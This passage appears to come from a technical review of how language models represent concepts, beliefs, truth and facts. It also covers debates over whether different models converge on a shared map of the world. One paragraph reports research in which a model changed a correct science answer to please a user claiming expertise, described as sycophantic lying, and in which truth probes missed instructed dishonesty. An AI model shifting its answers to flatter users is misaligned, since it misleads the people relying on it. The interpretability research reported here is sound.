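In October 2026 Storan and colleagues extended the proof from shifting every month by the same amount to any group of symmetries, meaning a set of changes that can be combined and undone. One of their examples is the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's 371 chorales. The chords' co-occurrences stay roughly the same when every chord moves by the same interval, or when the scale is mirrored, which turns major chords into minor ones. A perfectly symmetric table of co-occurrences captures 82% of the variation in the real table. For these symmetries, the theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords. In Bach the most prominent pair follows the circle of fifths from music theory, with C between F and G, and the predicted and actual positions had an average cosine of 0.98.

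In another example, Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that several language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches the night sky. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, this sphere should be the first in a series of patterns called spherical harmonics, which are the sphere's version of sines and cosines. Storan and colleagues found the later patterns in the predicted order in five of the seven models. Their evidence from text is weaker. They kept only four of 24 astronomy books, choosing those whose co-occurrences already correlated with positions in the sky, and the sphere they recovered had an average cosine of 0.55 with the true positions, compared with 0.92 for Mistral Large 2. They think the books were too short, at 131,000 tokens in total.

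Hierarchies have a similar explanation. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that the closer two words are in WordNet's tree of concepts, the more often they appear together. They proved that in an idealised tree with this property, the leading eigenvectors separate broad branches before finer ones. Among organisms, for example, one dimension separates animals from plants, and the next ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found the same order in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B.

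This is relevant to the dispute over whether the levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular. Park and colleagues had expected perpendicular levels because a model could then change "bird" to "fish" without disturbing "animal". Nava and Wyart built artificial embeddings by assuming only that co-occurrence declines smoothly with distance in the tree, and they got nearly the same angles. The arrangement may well be useful to a model, but co-occurrence could produce it even if it weren't.

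### From word embeddings to transformers

All these proofs concern word embeddings. The same shapes have been observed in language models, but the theory doesn't cover what a transformer does with context. In Gemma 2 2B, for instance, the vector for "May" alone is off the circle, but when "May" follows the words "The month of the year is", its vector moves towards its proper place on the circle over successive layers.

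*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers a possible link. It describes the average effect of attention over a corpus. This effect correlates strongly with word co-occurrence and predicts much of how each token's average vector changes through the layers. It also predicts the course of early training, which fits earlier findings, cited by Karkada and colleagues, that transformers learn pairwise statistics before more complicated ones.

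However, a model may not keep the structure it learns early. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) trained networks on an artificial language in which an added identification number left each context with only one possible next token. The networks first arranged their representations by meaning, then moved away from that arrangement late in training, though traces of it remained. Large language models may never reach that late stage, because they usually see most of their training text only a few times.

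Counting pairs also misses any pattern that involves three or more tokens at once. The other explanation starts from the fact that a language model has to predict from the whole context.

### What a good predictor has to keep track of

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) starts from computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction that came out of research on chaotic systems. The paper assumes that a process with hidden states generates the tokens. At each step, the process emits a token and moves to the next state. A reader sees only the tokens, so it can at best hold a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the text so far.

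Let b be the list of these probabilities. For each token x, let T(x) be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, starting from state i, emits x and moves to state j. After seeing x, the new belief is

b′ = b T(x) / (sum of the entries of b T(x))

This is Bayes' rule. Multiplying gives more weight to the states that were likely to produce x, and dividing makes the probabilities add up to one again.

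Their simplest example repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit forever, as in 011010011…, where the third, sixth and ninth digits are random. It has three hidden states, one for each token that can come next: the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point in the sequence gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first token is a 1, it was either the fixed 1 (probability 1/3) or a random digit that was 1 (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). Dividing both by their sum gives 2/3 and 1/3. The random digit follows the fixed 1, and the fixed 0 follows the random digit, so the next token is the random digit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3, as the second row of this table shows.

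| Text so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The reader's forecast for the next token is 50/50 before any token, after "10" and after "01", but the beliefs behind it differ. After "10" the next digit could be either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, while after "01" it must be the random one.

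The difference matters one step later. If the next token is 0 in both cases, the sequences become "100", which must continue with 1, and "010", which must continue with 0. A model that had kept only the 50/50 forecast would have to guess. Training scores the model's prediction at every position, so a distinction that is useless for the next token can still lower the loss at a later one. Any two pasts with different futures will eventually require different forecasts, so perfect prediction at every position needs information about the entire future.

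This is a theorem for a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries a single state forward. It is less clear for a transformer, because attention lets later positions recompute the belief from earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues therefore treated it as a hypothesis to test.

### Fractals and a process without pairs

The first test by Shai and colleagues used a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. Each token moves every point in the triangle according to the update formula, and repeating these moves produces a fractal, a pattern that contains copies of itself. The researchers trained a small transformer on the tokens alone, then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers of its final residual stream to the three probabilities. The mapped points formed the same fractal, which had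 emerged gradually during training and was still there when they fitted the map on a fifth of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, all the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle.

But in this process, beliefs that are far apart also give different next-token forecasts, so a model that represented only its forecasts could have produced much the same picture. The random-random-XOR process makes it possible to distinguish representations of beliefs from representations of forecasts. It repeatedly emits two random binary digits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An optimal reader moves among 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the transformer's representations of these states. Distances between the true belief states explained these measurements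 far better (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) than distances between next-token forecasts did (0.31).

This geometry was recoverable only from the activations of all the layers joined together. The final layer doesn't have to contain it, because only the next-token prediction has to reach the unembedding.

The XOR process also shows a limit of the word-pair explanation. Any two of its digits are statistically independent, so the normalised co-occurrence of 0 and 1 is zero and the theory of Karkada and colleagues would predict no structure. But the process does have structure in groups of three digits, and the transformer learned it.

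These experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They show only that a linear map can recover the beliefs from the activations. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network updates its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule.

### Beliefs in larger models

For natural language, a full belief state would have far more entries than a residual stream has dimensions, mainly because it needs one for every combination of hidden variables' values. If a text depends on five independent hidden variables with three states each, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and a belief over all of them needs 242 numbers (the last follows because they sum to one). Tracking each variable separately takes only two numbers each, or ten in all.

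In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on data of this kind. Each token was one of 432 arbitrary symbols that encoded the outputs of five hidden processes, and nothing in the data indicated that there were five. About 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the trained networks' activations, whereas a combined belief would have needed 135. Each process had its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others, even in networks with plenty of room for the combined belief. Replacing some tokens with random ones made the beliefs depend on one another, so tracking them separately lost information. The networks still started with about ten dimensions and added more only later, if at all. This suggests that training favours splitting the world into parts even when that makes predictions slightly worse.

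*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) took a step towards real language by steering Gemma-2-2B along one of eight unrelated directions from a sparse autoencoder while it wrote ordinary-looking text. Every 20 tokens or so, the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A small transformer trained only on this text learned to track which direction was active. A linear map from its activations matched the ideal reader's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text that jumped between the eight directions in any order, reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score came from recognising the directions and only a little from knowing their order.

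The transformer also arranged the eight states in a ring. This alone was weak evidence, since a memory of the previous state would pull each state's average towards its neighbours. Jerpelea therefore repeated the analysis using only tokens from before the first change of state. The ring was no longer the dominant pattern, but the true order still fitted a circle better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control models, the true order did not stand out. Jerpelea did not test the ring with interventions. The result is compatible with both explanations, because words typical of neighbouring states appear near each other more often, as the names of neighbouring months do.

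For models trained on ordinary text, the clearest evidence comes from an experiment with random numbers. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's forecasts matched the bell curve's mean and spread, and its activations lay on a smooth curved line as the mean varied. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the forecasts soon centred on the new mean but stayed too spread out for about 300 tokens, as one would expect after an abrupt change. When the researchers pushed the activations in a straight line towards a higher mean, the forecasts became much too spread out on the way, but moving the activations along the curved line kept the spread about right.

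In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for beliefs about language itself in Gemma-2-9B, without knowing in advance what they would be about. The search found 13 groups of sparse-autoencoder features that seemed to form triangles or pyramids, the shapes that beliefs over three or four states would fill. In five groups, the position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature, and none of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. Only one of the five also did well when Levinson steered the model with it. It seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person, but another model couldn't reliably recognise the second-person corner. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

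### Why so much of it is linear

Neither explanation requires beliefs to be readable by a linear map. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solved the XOR task perfectly, but its beliefs were not linear in the activations. Training must therefore have some bias toward linear solutions.

The output layer is part of the reason. The log ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the dot product of the final vector h with the difference of their unembedding vectors. Suppose a hidden property, such as whether a text is in English or French, shifts each of these log ratios by a fixed amount, whatever else the context contains. Changing the property must then move h by a vector whose dot product with each difference is fixed. If the differences span the whole space, only one vector fits, so the property must have a single direction. Real properties shift the log ratios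 by only roughly fixed amounts. A weaker version of the same pressure applies to earlier layers, because attention heads and MLPs also begin by multiplying the vector by a matrix.

Jiang and colleagues made a formal argument along these lines in 2024. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), they argued that the softmax and the cross-entropy loss together promote linear structure in the representations used for next-token prediction. The survey also describes 2025 work on facts made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. A linear map from subject to object tended to work for facts whose parts often appeared together in the training data, and to fail for facts whose parts rarely did.

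## How are facts stored, and do models know things they fail to say?

The shapes in the last section organise families of concepts, such as months or chords. To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model needs a stored link between one specific subject and one attribute.

### From subject to attribute

Between 2021 and 2023, several groups worked out how GPT-style models retrieve such a link. These models split "Needle" into two tokens, so the landmark's name ends with the token "le". Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so "le" is the first position where the model has the whole name available.

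In the early and middle layers, the vector at "le" changes from representing a word fragment to representing the landmark. Attention heads bring in information from "Space" and "Need", and MLPs add many attributes of the landmark, including its city, Seattle. Meanwhile, information about the relation, "is in downtown", collects at the final position. In later layers, attention heads at the final position read from "le" and copy the attribute that fits the relation. Mor Geva and colleagues tested this sequence in 2023 by blocking attention between chosen positions, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention from the final position to the relation words hurt the prediction most in earlier layers, while blocking its attention to the subject hurt most in later layers.

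The idea that MLPs supply the attributes goes back to 2021, when Geva and other colleagues described the MLP as a memory made of keys and values:

MLP(h) = f(k₁ · h) v₁ + f(k₂ · h) v₂ + …

The k's are the rows of the first matrix, the v's are the columns of the second, and f is the nonlinear function between them. When the input matches a key, the MLP adds the corresponding value to the residual stream. In the model they studied, keys in lower layers mostly matched surface patterns, such as a shared last word, while keys in upper layers matched topics. The formula only restates what an MLP does, so it doesn't imply that each key holds one fact. The neuron study by Shone and Dunlap suggests that facts are spread over many keys.

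### Tracing and editing a fact

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact. They ran a prompt normally and saved all the activations. Then they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, which made the correct answer improbable. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring a different part of the saved activations. Restoring the middle-layer MLP outputs at the subject's last token brought back much of the lost probability.

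They concluded that these MLPs store the fact, and tried to overwrite it. Let W be the second matrix of one such MLP, k the key for the Space Needle, and v a value that makes the model answer "Paris". The edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C is the average of kkᵀ over the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any other key q, the output changes in proportion to kᵀC⁻¹q, which is small if q has little to do with the Space Needle. The edited models often gave the new answer to rephrased questions too.

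Later work weakened the conclusion about storage. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing hardly predicted which layer was best to edit. An edit can override a fact in a place where the model doesn't store it, so a successful edit is poor evidence of location. Other researchers found that editing a fact often left related facts unchanged, such as which country the landmark is in. In 2024 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues showed that an answer can be the sum of several partial contributions. Some attention heads promote whatever goes with the subject, and others promote anything that fits the relation, such as the names of many cities. The model answers "Seattle" because both kinds of head promote it. The route through the subject's last token is therefore one important path among several.

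### A direction for truth

A model also has to process claims that contradict what it has stored. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, asked whether Llama-2 models represent the difference between true and false statements as a direction in their activations. They gave the models statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", followed by a request to label the statement as true or false. To find where truth might be represented, they replaced activations one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto, which makes the statement true. The answer moved towards "TRUE" when they replaced activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement or at the end of the prompt. The activations at the name probably represent the city, and those at the end of the prompt probably represent the answer, so Marks and Tegmark searched for truth at the end of the statement.

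Their simplest probe was the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy. When Marks and Tegmark computed this direction from statements about cities and added it to the activations for false statements about Spanish words, the 13-billion model's answers moved 85% of the way to those it gave for true statements. The direction from a logistic regression probe trained on the same data moved them only 33% of the way, although that probe classified the statements about as well. As with birth years, the best direction for reading a property wasn't the best one for changing it.

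Negated statements were harder for probes to classify. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but Paris and France are still closely associated. A probe trained only on statements without "not" may learn to detect such associations, and then it gets negated statements backwards. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. It was close to 1 for plain statements and close to 0 for negated ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. In 2024 Bürger and colleagues had explained the failures with two truth directions, one of which reverses under negation. Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing direction dominates in early layers and fades in later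 ones, and that the two are equally strong only around layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked.

They also found a limit that greater depth doesn't remove. Probes trained on plain statements about cities worked on two facts joined by "and", but not on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. For equations with two or three operations, even probes trained on the same kind of equation did badly. The direction seems to indicate whether a claim matches something the model can look up, but it seems much less reliable for claims that take several steps to work out.

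### True, often said, or about to be asserted

A probe that separates true statements from false ones might be detecting something that usually goes with truth, such as how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark could test this because negation can make the most probable ending false. For example, Llama-2-70B rates France as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". They trained probes on text that had nothing to do with facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tended to be improbable, so the truth direction isn't just a measure of probability. The interventions distinguish truth from probability less clearly, since the direction for likely text moved false statements 70% of the way to "TRUE" in the 13-billion-parameter model.

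Models may instead represent whether a statement is commonly believed. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, so their data can't separate "true" from "commonly believed". *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests how this could happen. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model can predict text better by tracking how accurate a document has been so far. A one-layer transformer trained on such data first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false statements along a line. If large models learn the distinction in the same way, they could represent a popular misconception as true if it appears mainly in otherwise reliable texts.

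In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of statements, including definitions, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes carried over well from one kind to another, but did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) when the model switched its answer to a science question after a user claiming to have a PhD preferred a different one. Ying and colleagues call this sycophantic lying, though the model may have deferred to an apparent expert and changed its estimate instead of hiding it. The probes also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected.

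A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them, so a general truth direction exists even though training on one kind of statement doesn't find it. But steering Llama-3.1-8B with the general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while directions specific to one kind of statement slightly increased it. Ying and colleagues therefore conclude that truth directions range from general to specific within the same model.

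*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives the clearest example of models representing whether a statement is true but answering wrongly. Laubrock asked six base models, which had only been pretrained, whether negated statements about cities were true. Probes recovered the truth of every statement in all six. He measured the models' own answers with d′, which is zero when the answers don't distinguish true statements from false ones, negative when they tend to get the two backwards, and at most 4.54 in this test. OLMo 2 scored 0.80 and Apertus scored −0.88, while two other base models answered perfectly. After training on example dialogues, OLMo 2 rose to 3.36 and Apertus to 4.54.

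Copying the trained models' middle-layer activations at the positions after the statement into the base models was enough to repair the answers. This suggests that the training mostly changed how the models used what they already represented. But in OLMo 2, copying the activations of the statement itself from a somewhat earlier layer produced 82% of the repair, so the representation of the statement had changed as well. Post-training does not always help. It made the models' answers less accurate on average when they judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, although probes could still distinguish the texts.

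### Facts that models store but don't produce

To compare what a model represents with what it says about ordinary facts, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge as the ability to rank answers. For each question, they collected correct and incorrect answers and calculated

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

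The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability of the answer, or from a probe on the model's activations. If the probe gives a higher K than every output-based score, the difference is called hidden knowledge.

They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B wrongly gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Ranking six candidate answers by probability put 3 of 8 pairs in the right order, while the probe ordered all 8 correctly. Over all questions and models, K was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best output-based score. The difference ranged from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma.

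For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases may be luck, because randomly ranking one correct and four wrong answers puts the correct one first a fifth of the time. The probe was also trained on labelled answers to other questions, while the output-based scores involved no training, so part of the gap could come from what the probe learned about good answers in general.

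Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used no probes in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, so they could test commercial models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four separate questions about it without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models of 2025, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about 26 to 34% of them directly. When the models could write out intermediate reasoning first, the failures dropped to 11 or 12%.

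Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it directly recalled only 63% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 85% from the most-visited. The passage may sometimes have helped a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to avoid guessable facts. Guessing also doesn't easily explain why, with reasoning, the models recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly but at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded.

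Training can also make stored answers easier to produce. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct short answers, without any written reasoning, and tested them on facts that didn't appear in this training. Accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B went from 30 to 46% correct. The original models could usually produce the same answers if they had 256 tries. Some of those answers could have been lucky guesses, but luck wouldn't explain why the trained models gave the correct answer on the first try. The method brought no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, whose questions are so obscure that the models got only about 5% right.

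### Facts that work in one direction

Calderon and colleagues required answers in both directions because of the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. Berglund's team trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The models could then say what Barrington had directed, but not who had directed "A Journey Through Time". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses that the reverse question has to be valid, since "Paris is a city" doesn't imply that a city is Paris.

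Next-token prediction explains much of this. When "Barrington" comes first in the text, training raises the probability of the film given the director, but never requires the model to predict the director from the film. In the key-value picture, Barrington is the key and the film is part of the value, and this training creates no key for the film. Meng and colleagues had noticed the same asymmetry when editing models, since changing a fact in both directions took two edits.

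*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined training methods that hide words and make the model fill them in. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy on reverse questions was near zero. One word-hiding method raised it to 86% on invented celebrities, and another to 45%. If the researchers never hid the name that the reverse question asked for, accuracy fell back to zero. Even the successful models seemed to store a fact and its reverse as separate entries, because the activations for the two were far apart and no consistent linear step connected them, though a more complicated connection remains possible.

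By 2026 the curse was weaker in large models but still present. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it was reversed. Written reasoning shrank the gap from about 9 points to 2. Changing the training data also helps. According to *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders makes forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a different mix of training data to raise a small model's success from near zero to 50%. Popular facts appear on the web in both orders, which may be one reason the gap is modest in models trained on so much text.

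Calderon and colleagues propose that the models have learned the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. They found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. But a multiple-choice question puts the missing name into the prompt. If a model is asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and sees "Oasis" among the options, it can use the forward link alone to recall where Oasis first played and check whether the venue matches. Written reasoning could also help by producing candidates for the model to check this way. Gekhman and colleagues also probed activations after the model had seen a candidate answer, so some of the hidden knowledge they found may be the ability to recognise an answer.

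### When does a model know something?

These studies use different standards for knowledge, so Gemma-2-9B counts as knowing who makes the Volvo B58 by the ranking standard but almost certainly not by the four-question standard. The model is in a similar position to a person who can't think of a name but picks it out of a list at once, and most people would say that person knows the name.

The comparison works less well for a fact that only a researcher's probe can detect. According to *Representation in large language models*, an internal state represents something if it carries information that the system uses to behave reliably in relation to that thing. Facts that GPT-5 recovers by reasoning plausibly meet this standard. After pretraining alone, Apertus carried perfect information about which negated statements were true, but its answers tended to be wrong, so it is hard to argue that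 it knew.

The reversal curse complicates even the successful cases. Beckmann and Queloz describe factual understanding as an internal connection between features, such as those for Michael Jordan and basketball players. People who learn that Barrington directed a film can normally use the connection in both directions. A model may have a connection only from the director to the film, so it could say which film Barrington directed but not who directed that film. Whether it "knows that Barrington directed the film" would then depend on which question it was asked.

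## Do different models arrive at the same map of the world?

Most of the studies of stored facts looked inside one model at a time. If two separately trained models arrange the same facts in the same way, the arrangement must come from something they share, which could be the world or the text they learned from.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, whatever kind of data they train on. Huh and colleagues describe images and text as two views of one world, and conjecture that models trained on either will come to represent it similarly. If so, text may be enough to recover the structure of the world, including parts that people learn by looking.

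### Counting shared neighbours

Vectors from two models are hard to compare directly. One model may use 768 numbers and the other 3,200, and no coordinate of the first corresponds to any coordinate of the second. But one can compare which items each model places close together. Huh and colleagues gave an image model a set of pictures and a language model the captions of the same pictures. For each item i they found the k nearest pictures and the k nearest captions, and calculated

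sᵢ = (number of neighbours that appear in both lists) / k

The average of sᵢ over all items is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Suppose there are five captioned pictures and k is 2:

| Item | Two nearest pictures | Two nearest captions | sᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 1 |
| Car | bus, dog | bus, cat | 1/2 |
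| Bus | car, wolf | car, dog | 1/2 |

The score is 4/5, or 0.8. Random neighbours would score k/(n − 1) on average for n items, which is 0.5 here, so 0.8 is less impressive than it looks. The wolf and the dog also match partly because there are few other animals in the set. If you added a thousand more, the picture nearest to the wolf might be a husky in the same pose, while the nearest caption might be about another wolf, in a zoo. The two models would then disagree about the wolf's neighbours, even though both would still separate animals from vehicles.

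Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and ten neighbours, and found that more capable language models agreed better with image models.

### From a thousand items to fifteen million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested how the score changes when there are more possible neighbours. They compared DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, with the language model OpenLlama-3B. On the original 1,024 items the score was 0.135, meaning that the two models shared an average of 1.35 of each item's ten nearest neighbours. When they searched for the same items' neighbours among 15 million captioned images, the score fell to 0.008. When they compared only the nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

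A score of 0.008 is far above chance, which is less than one in a million for a collection that large, but it amounts to about one shared neighbour for every twelve queries. Most of the matches that Koepke and colleagues examined in the larger collections were near-duplicates that their clean-up had missed, such as a picture cropped a few pixels differently.

A larger collection makes the test harder for any two models, so the researchers also ran it on pairs of models of the same kind. Two language models, or two image models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Each kind of model therefore has a consistent pattern of which items are close together, but the pattern differs between the two kinds. When the researchers set the neighbourhood to always contain 1% of the collection, the score hardly changed. The original test used the ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 items, which is also about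 1%, so it had measured agreement about broad groups.

The reported trend of stronger models aligning better also weakened. With the 1,024 items, recent language models aligned less closely with DINOv2 than the trend among older models would predict from their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to next-token prediction. With a million items and ten neighbours, stronger models no longer aligned better, though the trend returned when the neighbourhood was 1% of the collection. Smaller experiments with video and audio also found that the score fell as collections grew.

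Koepke and colleagues tested whether the captions were too short to contain the fine detail. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, with machine-written captions of up to 500 words. This time they ranked all pairs of items by distance in each model and correlated the rankings. Different image models correlated at 0.82 or more. The agreement between images and captions rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, where it was only 51 to 58% of the level for two image models. None of the twelve language models they tried closed the gap.

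Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but organise the detail differently. The ImageNet figures support this less well than the neighbour counts do. When they ranked only pairs within the same category, agreement reached 77 to 85% of the level for image models. Agreement on the category averages was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models. By this measure, the models agreed about as well on the detail within categories as on how the categories are arranged, but much less well when all pairs were ranked together.

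### Why the studies disagree

Other researchers have reached conclusions that sound incompatible with these, partly because they compare different things. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they represent. Some measures compare the pattern of similarities among all the items, and these scores rise when the vectors have more dimensions relative to the number of items, even if the two sets of vectors are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. If one model has 24 layers and the other has 32, there are 768 pairs, so the best score will be fairly high even if every match is due to chance.

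To correct for both problems, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers. If c is a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed, the corrected score is

(observed score − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if the observed score is below c. After this correction the trend in the overall measures largely disappeared. The models still agreed on which items were neighbours, though not on how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that models converge only on local neighbourhoods.

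Koepke and colleagues point out that ten neighbours among about a thousand items is not very local. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the comparison changed two things at once, because the local measure considered only which items are related, while the overall measures depended on numerical similarities or distances. The paper introduces an overall measure that does not compare distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each model, then counts the links that both models share. This agreement survived the correction and generally rose with model size. When the distances also had to match, agreement weakened for both neighbours and overall links. The models therefore seem to converge much more on which items are related than on how closely they are related.

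The quality of the captions also matters. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 generative language models with the image model DINOv3. On long, careful descriptions written by people, language models that scored better on a general knowledge test also aligned better with the image model (a correlation of 0.66). The correlation was still 0.59 after another model cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length was probably not what helped. The correlation was 0.46 for the noisier Wikipedia captions and 0.26 for a set of short synthetic captions, and the latter could be chance.

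Herbst and colleagues conclude that the trend persists for newer models when the captions are clean and informative. This is compatible with most of what Koepke and colleagues found. Herbst's team used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so they too were measuring agreement about broad groups. They also calculated one correlation across old and new models, which can be positive even if the newest models have stopped improving. Koepke's team instead tested whether a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer ones. Both teams found that models of the same kind agree far more than image and language models do. With the better captions, the score between image and language models rose above 0.3 but stayed well below the roughly 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

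An accurate caption can still leave out much of what could be said about a picture. In *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, Kutlu (2026) treats a caption's vector as the sum of a part shared by all captions of the scene and a part specific to that caption. The second part acts as noise, which lowers measured agreement more for some models than for others. With single captions of video clips, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters agreed better with the vision model DINOv2 than every 7-billion-parameter language model in the study. After Kutlu corrected for the noise, the encoder scored below every model in one family of language models. Some apparent differences in how well models match the world may therefore come from how sensitive the models are to wording.

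### Is the mismatch in the data?

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) that larger models won't fix the mismatch because it is inherent in the data. Their examples come from COCO, a set of photographs with several human-written captions each. Two photographs of city streets had a cosine similarity of 0.96 in the image model, but their captions, which described red double-decker buses in one case and an old building with a spire in the other, had a similarity of only 0.44. Two photographs of small birds on branches had nearly the same captions (0.97) but an image similarity of −0.06. Across the whole dataset, the typical difference between image similarity and caption similarity was 3.3 times the difference between two text models.

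A linear map can translate one model's concepts into another's exactly only if every sum that holds in the first model also holds in the second. If "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" among the image vectors, it must also do so among the word vectors. Gideoni and colleagues collected photographs for 746 concepts and tested 15,455 analogies of the king-and-queen kind. Every text model had the right answer among its top ten guesses more than 75% of the time, while every image model did so less than 45% of the time.

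This is good evidence against a perfect match, but weaker evidence against a useful one. Analogies hold only approximately even in text models, so an approximate map might still be useful. Some of the analogies also involve countries, and an average of five to ten photographs is an odd way to represent a country. But the failure has practical consequences. In systems that connect an image model to a language model, Gideoni and colleagues produced a blind spot by leaving a concept out of the paired training data, even though each model already represented the concept separately.

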